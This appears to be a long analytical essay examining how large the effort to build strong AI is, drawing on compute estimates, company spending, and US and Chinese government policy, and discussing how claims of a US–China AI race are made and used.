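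Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, in a list that runs to mid-2025. They came from 12 organisations, including three Chinese ones (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Only xAI's Grok-3 and possibly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch labels its estimate for Opus 4 speculative. Epoch later added xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run.

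That is surely too low for late 2026. Assuming an H100 runs at 40 percent of its rated speed, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours if they had all been in one place and used for nothing else. The leading developers no longer publish the figures needed to settle the question. Without them, Epoch often infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, and in tests on models with known compute those inferences were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also found 22 models that might belong on the 10²⁵ list but couldn't confirm that they do.

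Models above the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP are becoming common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that there will be between 103 and 306 of them by the end of 2028. Counting models above a fixed threshold therefore tends to show a widening field, even if the few leading developers are pulling further ahead.

The count can also miss important developers. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1, yet DeepSeek reported that V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 on many tests. Safe Superintelligence, Alibaba and Moonshot are also absent, so the count has included Aramco but not four of the ten developers in the table.

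### Who holds the chips?

Epoch's central estimates for the five developers with figures in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents in use at the end of 2025. The chip industry had sold about 20 million by then. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were working, and the five developers' share was 38 percent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, with OpenAI alone at 10 to 15 percent.

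Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use from companies like these.

Both figures may rise. In 2025 OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power while the world's total tripled. As an illustration, Epoch supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent and keep up that pace. After *t* years their share would be

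20% × (4/3)*ᵗ*,

which doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 percent in a little under five. It obviously can't continue for much longer than that. Once the leaders use most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as the chip supply, and Epoch calculates that a fourfold increase every year would then require total AI investment to more than double annually. It thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically.

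### How much of this is research?

AI companies use a large part of their computing power for inference, which means running models to answer customers' requests. This work doesn't directly help build strong AI. According to Epoch's reading of press reports, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between inference and research in 2025, with a larger share going to research in 2024.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of it paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5. The other 90 percent went to smaller-scale experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. Epoch calculated that share by estimating what the final runs would have cost at cloud prices and subtracting this from reports of OpenAI's total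 spending. The 90 percent figure could be off by a fair amount, but most of the money would still have gone to work other than the final runs.

If most of the cost lies in finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer can repeat the result for a fraction of the price, as Epoch points out. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 covered only the final training run, not its earlier research and experiments. A leader who stops would therefore be easier to replace than its budget suggests. But followers still need a leader to learn from, so we can't infer much from this about who would make the next advance if the companies with the biggest research budgets all stopped.

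Anthropic divided its compute spending in 2025 much as OpenAI did. Epoch AI estimated from press reports of the company's projections that its expenses totaled $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and training compute and $2.7 billion for inference. Research and training therefore accounted for about 60 percent of compute spending.

We can use these shares to make a rough estimate for 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute this year, and half of that is $25 billion. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter, $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about $29 billion, and 60 percent of that is about $17 billion. Together, the two companies would spend about $40 billion on research compute. The shares may well have changed since 2025, because both companies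 have many more customers to serve, so the total could plausibly be $30 billion or $50 billion. Even $30 billion is more than twenty thousand times the cost of Goertzel's fifteen-person team.

Sutskever has used the same distinction to argue that his company is less outmatched than it looks. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion, and that its competitors spend part of their larger sums on inference and product work. His argument is reasonable for 2024, when OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute. But $3 billion is all his company had raised in its first year and a half, and OpenAI may now spend that much on research in about six weeks, so his strategy depends on having a better idea.

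### Why $725 billion is the wrong figure

After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, according to the Financial Times. In July, Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its plan from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion (GSFM, *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World*, 2026). That increase alone brings the total to about $740 billion. Epoch AI expects the largest cloud companies to spend over $1 trillion in 2027 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

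Capital spending goes to lasting assets such as land, buildings, power equipment and chips, and at Amazon also to warehouses. A data centre that opens in 2026 will run for many years, and much of its work will be for people with no interest in AGI. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses using Google's own models. By outside estimates, Meta used about half of its AI chips in mid-2025 for frontier AI and half for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. The laboratories also use part of the compute they receive for inference.

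The same dollar can also be counted twice. Amazon and Google record the chips they buy as capital spending, then rent them to Anthropic, which records the rent as an expense. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and lease payments, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Only $69.8 billion of that is due within twelve months. Adding the $895 billion to the cloud companies' spending plans would count many of the same machines twice and combine figures that cover different periods.

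Research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic comes to about $40 billion, roughly a twentieth of the $740 billion figure for construction. The comparison is loose because the $40 billion is mostly rent, and it omits DeepMind, Meta and salaries at all of these companies. Doubling the $40 billion to allow for these omissions would still put research on strong AI at only around a tenth of the $740 billion.

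### How much does a stated aim prove?

Talk of superintelligence helps companies attract researchers who could work anywhere and investors who want a share of the largest possible prize. According to Epoch, Zuckerberg personally delivered soup to researchers he wanted to hire for his new laboratory, offered them enormous pay, and promised "industry-leading levels of compute". The laboratory's name, Meta Superintelligence Labs, presumably helped recruit them too. Epoch's notes on company data also warn that firms sometimes make false claims despite the legal risks.

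Companies may also understate their aims. *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against building AGI, holds that the real commercial attraction is replacing workers outright, and that most companies and investors avoid saying so in public. Labour makes up a substantial part of the roughly $100 trillion world economy, so even a small share of that labour would be worth trillions a year. This is a critic's inference about motives, but it fits OpenAI's definition of AGI.

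A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its aims than its statements. Safe Superintelligence went without products, and so without revenue, to focus on research. OpenAI and Anthropic have put at least half of their compute into research while customers were asking for more compute, but a company that only wanted to sell the best programming assistant might do the same. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments show that it expects huge demand for AI, and the chips would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.

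xAI is a more doubtful case. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, together with part of Colossus 2. A company convinced that the winner of the race would dominate everyone else should hardly hand a rival that much computing power at any price. Perhaps Musk needed the money to expand Colossus 2 to its planned 1.4 million H100 equivalents, in which case this was a way of staying in the race. Still, it looks more like the ordinary behaviour of a business with spare capacity than like a contest for a decisive strategic advantage.

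Whether companies sincerely intend to build superintelligence may matter less to the inevitability claim than it seems. On the step-by-step reading of Vinge, they need only want the next profitable improvement, which at present is often an AI that is better at building AI. Anthropic's plan to close this loop would make commercial sense even to a manager who thought superintelligence was impossible. Sincerity would matter more if governments tried to restrict only superintelligence, because companies that had used the word mainly to raise money would lose little by dropping it.

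The effort is now very large. About five developers are doing the most expensive work, and a wider group can train serious models for much less money. That group is broad enough that another company could plausibly replace one that drops out, especially because developers can rent chips. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, the chips it rents would go back to Microsoft, Oracle and its other suppliers, which would have a strong commercial reason to rent them to a competitor, much as Musk did with Colossus 1. Renting also gives a few owners unusual control, since a developer could not get access to most of the world's AI computing power if five companies refused to rent it out.

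## Are governments racing to build superhuman AI?

A government can race to build superhuman AI by running its own programme, or by leaving the work to companies and refusing to restrain them for fear that a rival state will get ahead. The United States is clearly doing the latter. There is much less evidence that either the United States or China is running its own programme.

### A second Manhattan Project?

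The most explicit official call for a race came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, named after the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition is closer to superintelligence than to what most companies mean by AGI.

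They wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the US system for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before serving ordinary customers. Private companies would still have done much of the building, but with public money and priority access to scarce parts.

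All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but they had no power to carry out its recommendations. As far as the public record shows, Congress has not funded a programme of this kind. The defence act it passed in December 2025 told the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, including AGI, but that is not a programme to build AGI.

President Trump invoked the Manhattan Project when he ordered the Genesis Mission, a year after the Commission's report. The Department of Energy programme combines government supercomputers and scientific data to train models, and uses AI agents to speed up research in fields such as nuclear fusion and new materials. The department's first announced investments totalled about $320 million, less than one percent of the roughly $40 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic may spend on research compute in 2026. The mission might produce methods that help build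 strong AI, but its stated purpose is to speed up science.

The US government's main AI strategy, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. Its proposals include removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes two of Trump's advisers. David Sacks said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The United States could win the race Sacks describes by selling enough chips and software, even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

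The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, but that money covers military AI in general.

In October 2026 Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In official use "Super Intelligence" now just means AI, so the name doesn't imply a programme to build superhuman AI. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* describes a panel that coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role. Trump's announcement, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, gives it the job of dealing with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", so he sees a race, but he has not been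 given laboratories or chips to compete in it.

The strongest American action against a rival's AGI may be the attempt to slow China down. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Transformer traces the policy partly to officials and advisers who worried that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and reports that this fear grew after ChatGPT appeared. Even if the controls don't speed up American research, they cost US chipmakers money, which makes them better evidence of what officials believe than a speech. The debate over the controls has since become more closely tied to superhuman AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as central to whether the US should enforce the controls strictly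 or use them in bargaining.

### Officials against slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow capability growth so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Trump rejected the idea, arguing that the United States had to keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026).

House Speaker Mike Johnson also pointed to China, warning that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). He wanted Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). Two days later he said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, *Johnson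 says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who manages relations with China on AI, had gone further a few days before Amodei's essay, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). On 15 September a member of Congress suggested to him that it wasn't important who developed superintelligence first. Bessent disagreed, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】貝森特強調美國須保持對華AI技術領先* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* gives his reply as "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this."

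Bessent's answer assumes that developers could control a superintelligence, which many supporters of a slowdown doubt. Who those developers are matters a great deal if they can control it. But if nobody can, a loss of control in California might be as bad for Americans as one in Beijing, and being first would be worth much less.

Bessent did support holding AI companies responsible for what they build. He told the same hearing that this was the best safeguard and urged lawmakers to refuse the companies a liability exemption, FedScoop reported in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations between companies, which Bessent treated as a request for "a blank check". So the administration was unwilling to slow the companies down itself, and Bessent, its lead official on the subject, also opposed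 giving them legal help to slow down together.

Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that Bessent cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a step towards AGI and urged Congress to support American open-source models. These positions are in tension. Chinese laboratories can download American open-weight models, so a government that expected the first AGI to dominate the world would have good reason to discourage developers from publishing models near the frontier. Supporting open models makes more sense if the US is competing for customers.

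These officials are racing in the sense used here, in which each side goes faster or takes less care because it expects the other to, because they gave China as their reason for refusing restraint. It is unclear from their statements whether they would accept restraint if China did too. Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews, but days later the United States was preparing to propose an emergency AI notification system to China (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

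### What China's plans ask for

American fears of losing an AI race began in July 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. It supported basic research on many approaches, including brain-inspired computing. Leading the world in AI could include leading it in AGI, but China could also meet the plan's industrial targets with better cameras, factory robots and translation software.

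The AI Plus initiative, which China's State Council set out in detail in August 2025, is mostly about putting AI to use. It aims for over 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030, with applications in science, industry, consumption and public services. The publication Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in it.

AGI does appear in other official texts. In April 2023 the Politburo, the small group at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, said that the country should attach importance to developing AGI, build an environment for innovation and guard against the risks. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China released in March 2026, includes a promise to "explore development paths" for AGI. That is a modest commitment, and Transformer reads it as a sign that the government hasn't settled on an approach. Still, these repeated mentions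 suggest that the Chinese state has some interest in AGI.

### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, accept that China wants to lead in AI. But in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, they argue that the state isn't trying to reach AGI first. They write that most of its influential policy advisers see current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI. They add that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that there were no signs of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. They say the state mainly wanted to use AI to move the economy away from low-cost exports.

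Transformer adds that the government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state effort on the Silicon Valley model would need. It also cites a *People's Daily* article in which the state's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country that sees AI this way will want it in every factory and won't necessarily mind if another country develops it first.

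Some of the evidence that China isn't racing is weaker than it looks. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point to a planned AI law, a new association for AI safety and Premier Li Qiang's call for international cooperation. Those are good reasons to think China takes the risks seriously, but a government can write safety rules and race at the same time, as many American developers say they do. Transformer compares about $2 billion in funding for the Chinese developer Zhipu with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but funding for companies is little evidence of what the state wants.

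Spending is also an unreliable guide to China's intentions, because a state that badly wanted AGI but lacked chips might behave much like one that preferred using AI in industry. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, partly because of American controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it therefore wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on ever-larger training runs, and that spreading AI through the economy suits China's industrial strengths. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes the developers' other priorities to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy.

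### The contrary evidence

The best case on the other side starts with Chinese research that is very different from OpenAI's. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had experts assess Chinese scientific papers and concluded in 2023 that China's public claim to be working towards AGI was genuine. They have long followed Chinese work on brain-inspired AI, which tries to copy how brains learn and reason. In 2025 they described a programme in Wuhan that uses AI systems across the city so that the systems can learn from the real world. If Chinese researchers expect to reach AGI by such routes, counting only their large language models and data centres would miss some of the effort.

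Local governments have openly funded this kind of work. In 2020 Beijing backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence under Zhu Songchun, who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 the city published measures to promote AGI, covering computing power, data and research. That March Zhu asked for AGI to have the same strategic status as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that built China's nuclear weapons and launched a satellite. His request closely resembles the American commissioners' proposal.

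Both sides can cite Zhu as evidence. CSET's researchers see him as a state-backed scientist who openly pursues AGI. Transformer argues that Chinese experts don't share Silicon Valley's idea of the race, and cites Zhu's doubts about large language models and his belief that general intelligence needs a body that can interact with the physical world. The two readings are compatible, because Zhu wants China to reach AGI but thinks the Americans are going about it the wrong way. He also had to ask the state for a national effort, which suggests that it did not yet have one.

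Other evidence that people cite for a Chinese race doesn't establish that China is trying to build superintelligence. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee and its partners (2026) finds that China deliberately uses open-weight models to make other countries dependent on it, backed by state policy and capital. That would be a serious matter for American companies and security agencies, but it isn't a programme to build a superintelligence. The Chinese military is also seeking advanced Nvidia chips, as UA.News describes in *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. This shows that it wants better military AI, but not how general that AI is meant to be.

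State funding has grown. In 2025 China launched a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (a little over $8 billion), and several cities have bought stakes in Zhipu. The fund is far larger than the Genesis Mission's first investments, but it covers the whole AI industry and is only about a sixth of Alibaba's 380 billion yuan.

A desire for AGI isn't enough to prove that China is racing. Strong evidence would include central orders that put AGI ahead of adoption, a large share of the country's best chips going to one or two training efforts, or officials loosening safety rules because they feared an American lead. Nobody can prove that China isn't racing, because a secret programme wouldn't appear in a five-year plan. But the case against a race would be much stronger if the state kept its chips spread across many uses even after it could get enough of them, or held back a Chinese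 company that was close to superintelligence. For now, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke seem right that no crash programme is visible, though parts of the Chinese state do seem to fund AGI research deliberately, as CSET's researchers say.

A few other governments do too, on a much smaller scale. South Korea said in 2025 that it would seek about 1 trillion won, or roughly $700 million, for research on core AGI technology. One of Japan's Moonshot research goals is to have robots by 2050 that learn, adapt and improve their own intelligence. South Korea's planned funding and Japan's 2050 target don't suggest that either country is racing the largest American laboratories.

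### How companies promoted the race

The investigation in Transformer examines why so many Americans became sure of China's intentions when the evidence is this mixed. It draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, so it isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of China. But much of it concerns public statements and lobbying, which other people can check.

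In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money to help OpenAI keep up, according to a *New Yorker* account that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. Seth Baum's survey of AGI projects that year found only small ones in China. He could have missed a secret project, but nobody has since produced evidence of the one Altman described. The episode resembles the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

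Companies soon began citing competition with China to argue against regulation and for more government spending. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restrictions on facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2023 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022 and stood to gain from the bigger Pentagon AI budget it was pressing for.

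In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The website warned that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the government before the AI Action Plan, and used the rivalry to support requests including faster data-centre construction and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. The policy researcher Samm Sacks told Transformer that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

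Agreeing that there is a race with China settles very little about policy, because companies use the rivalry to justify both selling chips to China and withholding them. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on these sales, arguing that China must not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's business, although Anthropic's has also been part of its thinking about safety.

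### Can the belief make itself true?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. American leaders who believe that China is sprinting towards AGI will remove regulations and cut off China's supply of chips. Chinese leaders will then see the US as seeking dominance through AGI, and may decide they need to build it first. In a trust dilemma, that would be enough to start a race neither government wanted.

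The evidence that American rhetoric is pushing China to race is mostly anecdotal so far. Sacks was at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 when the US AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant complained that its opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is an example of American rhetoric weakening Chinese advocates of caution, but there is no visible sign yet that China has decided to sprint in response.

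American calls for restraint can also deepen suspicion. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) interviewed Chinese commentators who thought that Amodei and his critics in Washington both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader whose advantage is shrinking naturally wants everyone else to slow down. He didn't expect any company to slow down itself: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said the United States assumes that others will do to it what it would do to them.

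A state newspaper presumably chose experts who would say this sort of thing, but the experts had some basis for it. Amodei paired his plan for pacing with a request for stronger chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese laboratories that train their models on the outputs of American ones. He wanted American companies to have a bigger lead so that they could slow down without falling behind. To someone in Beijing, that looks a lot like an attempt to win.

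The main reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a story can be true even if companies profit from it. Oil companies had an interest in warning about dependence on foreign oil, and the dependence was real. Showing that Altman's claim was a sales pitch in 2017 doesn't establish what China will do in 2027. Alibaba and DeepSeek already say they are pursuing AGI or superintelligence, and the state could decide to back them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has also stressed how much Xi has centralized power, so if he changed his mind, policy might change quickly. American policy has shifted too. Within about two years, officials who feared losing an AGI race gave way to advisers who dismissed imminent AGI, and then a Treasury Secretary saw Mythos as a step towards AGI.

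That reply is fair, but even if China decided to race, it would need time to acquire the means. According to UA.News, the Commission's 2026 report found that Chinese chipmakers still lagged behind Nvidia and that the gap in computing power remained large. It also found that Chinese companies had used Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, so counting only the chips in China overstates their disadvantage. Even so, if Beijing decided to build the world's biggest training cluster, doing so would probably take years, and other countries would have a good chance of noticing.

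How reassuring that is depends on how large a lead Americans think they need. Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, spoke to people in Washington who wanted to widen that lead before slowing down. She reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that when she asked how large a lead would be enough, none of them could give a clear answer.

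## How can a claim about the size of AI research be checked?

Anyone who wants a bigger lead over China before slowing down needs a way to measure that lead, and the result depends heavily on what they count. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, China published about 23 percent of the world's AI papers in 2023 and the United States about 9 percent, but American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024 and Chinese institutions 15.

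### What each measure leaves out

The last column of the table shows whether each measure tends to overstate or understate how much work is going into strong AI.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Organised efforts, each as one | Size, speed, secret work | Too much weight on small projects, too little on large ones |
| Researchers | People employed | Skill, equipment, work done by AI | Too high if it includes sales and support staff, too low where AI does much of the work |
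| Papers | Published results | Unpublished company research | Too low for secretive companies, too high for universities |
| Money | Spending, investment or pledges | What the money bought | Usually too high |
| Compute | Chips, or calculations performed | Better methods, and what the chips are for | Too high if it includes serving customers, too low for efficient developers |

A count of projects is useful for purposes such as working out how many parties would have to sign an agreement, but it can be an odd measure of size. Fitzgerald and colleagues listed OpenCog and SingularityNET separately in their 2020 survey, although Goertzel led both, and they dropped a project in Buffalo after its leaders retired. They warned that even a project's size may be a misleading guide to its ability to build AGI, which also depends on talent, computing power, management and whether the technical approach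 can work at all.

Counting papers was a better way to measure AI research when the leading laboratories published most of what they found. A count now probably misses much of the most important work. For example, OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety.

Spending is easy to add up, but the same sum buys different amounts of research in different places. When companies bid against each other for the same few hundred people, spending rises even if nobody does any more research.

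Compute is harder to exaggerate because chips take up space and use electricity. But an outsider can't easily tell how much of it goes to research, and measuring compute gives little weight to work that is mostly thinking. Anthropic said that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the company cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model.

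### One laboratory in 2020

DeepMind was one of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, so it made up 1.4 percent of the field by count.

DeepMind had about 1,000 employees, according to TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021). The 68 smaller projects had roughly 400 to 1,000 people between them. The other three large projects are harder to count, partly because many of the Human Brain Project's scientists also had other work. If those three had between 500 and 1,000 full-time staff altogether, DeepMind employed between a third and just over half of everyone in the field. That estimate is too high, because a separate division did applied work for Google and many employees weren't researchers. If only half of its staff worked on AGI, its share was between 20 and 36 percent.

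DeepMind's share of spending was even higher than its share of staff. In its accounts for 2020, DeepMind reported administration expenses of £780 million, or about $1 billion. If the small projects spent $100,000 to $200,000 per person, OpenAI spent $100 million to $300 million, and the two brain simulations spent about $120 million together, then the projects other than DeepMind spent $260 million to $620 million. That leaves DeepMind with 60 to 80 percent of the total. Part of the difference between its shares of spending and staff comes from pay. DeepMind's staff costs were roughly £470,000 per employee, several times what a small project could offer, and its researchers were surely not several times as productive as everyone else's.

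It also matters which line of the accounts is used. DeepMind's staff costs barely changed between 2019 and 2020, but its reported turnover rose from £266 million to £826 million, which would suggest that the laboratory had tripled in a year if turnover were used to measure effort. All of that turnover came from other companies in Google's parent group, which paid DeepMind for research. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* mentions a suggestion that the increase was partly creative accounting. Analytics Drift reports that staff costs rose from £467 million to £473 million, but TechTalks gives £467 million for 2020 and ITPro gives £473 million for 2019, so they may have fallen by 1 percent.

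Published training runs give a completely different picture. With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, OpenAI used about

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

DeepMind's best-known system that year was AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Epoch AI's database lists AlphaFold 2's training compute as about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth as much.

| Measure, 2020 | DeepMind's share |
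|---|---|
| Projects on the survey's list | 1.4% |
| Staff of all 72 projects | 20–53% |
| Spending by all 72 projects | 60–80% |
| Training compute of AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3 combined | 1% |

The middle two rows depend on guesses about the other projects, but even large errors in those guesses wouldn't bring DeepMind's figure close to 1.4 percent. The last row covers only two final training runs, and DeepMind must have used far more than 1 percent of the two laboratories' computing power over the year. Yet it's the only row that would have drawn attention to OpenAI in the summer of 2020. Spending was a good measure of which laboratory was largest, but it was a poor guide to where the next big change would come from. The cloud company Lambda estimated that training GPT-3 would have cost about $4.6 million at the cheapest cloud prices, less than half a percent of DeepMind's annual expenses.

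### What is the research for?

We can't tell from any of these measures whether the work leads towards strong AI, and the intentions of the people doing it are only a partial guide. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network he had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Their success persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. The engineers who designed those cards were trying to make games look better, but they contributed more to today's general-purpose models than the staff of Cyc, who were trying to build strong AI.

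Counting only people who say they are building strong AI leaves out work like that of the graphics engineers, but counting everything that might help would take in most of the chip industry. It is probably best to give both figures and say which is which. For 2026, the low figure might be the roughly $40 billion for research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the high figure might be the big technology companies' $740 billion of capital spending.

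The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, surveyed researchers about their aims and expectations (AAAI 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about a fifth were students, 67 percent worked mainly in universities, 19 percent worked mainly in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Van der Weij highlights two results in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Given a choice of priorities, 77 percent preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23 percent preferred pursuing AGI directly. And 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

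Those percentages may not describe all 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the results come from about 150 to 260 people who were interested enough to answer.

Press coverage also overstated the second result. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, applied it to language models, although the question was about current AI approaches in general. Gizmodo's headline, *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, went further, since a researcher can doubt that scaling alone will be enough and still think that scaled-up models will be part of the answer. Many respondents seem to have had a combination in mind. Of those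 who answered on reasoning, 62 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, which means based on explicit rules and logic.

The survey is decent evidence that AGI was not the main goal of most academic AI researchers in 2024 and early 2025. It's weaker evidence about where the field is going. Most respondents didn't work for companies, and the five or so developers with the biggest budgets can pursue AGI whatever the majority thinks. The forecast about scaling is also nearly two years old, and the people who gave it hadn't seen models that do research-level mathematics, so some of them might now answer differently.

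### When AI does the research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. None had reached AL5, which would require Claude to find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution and put it into use without human help, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

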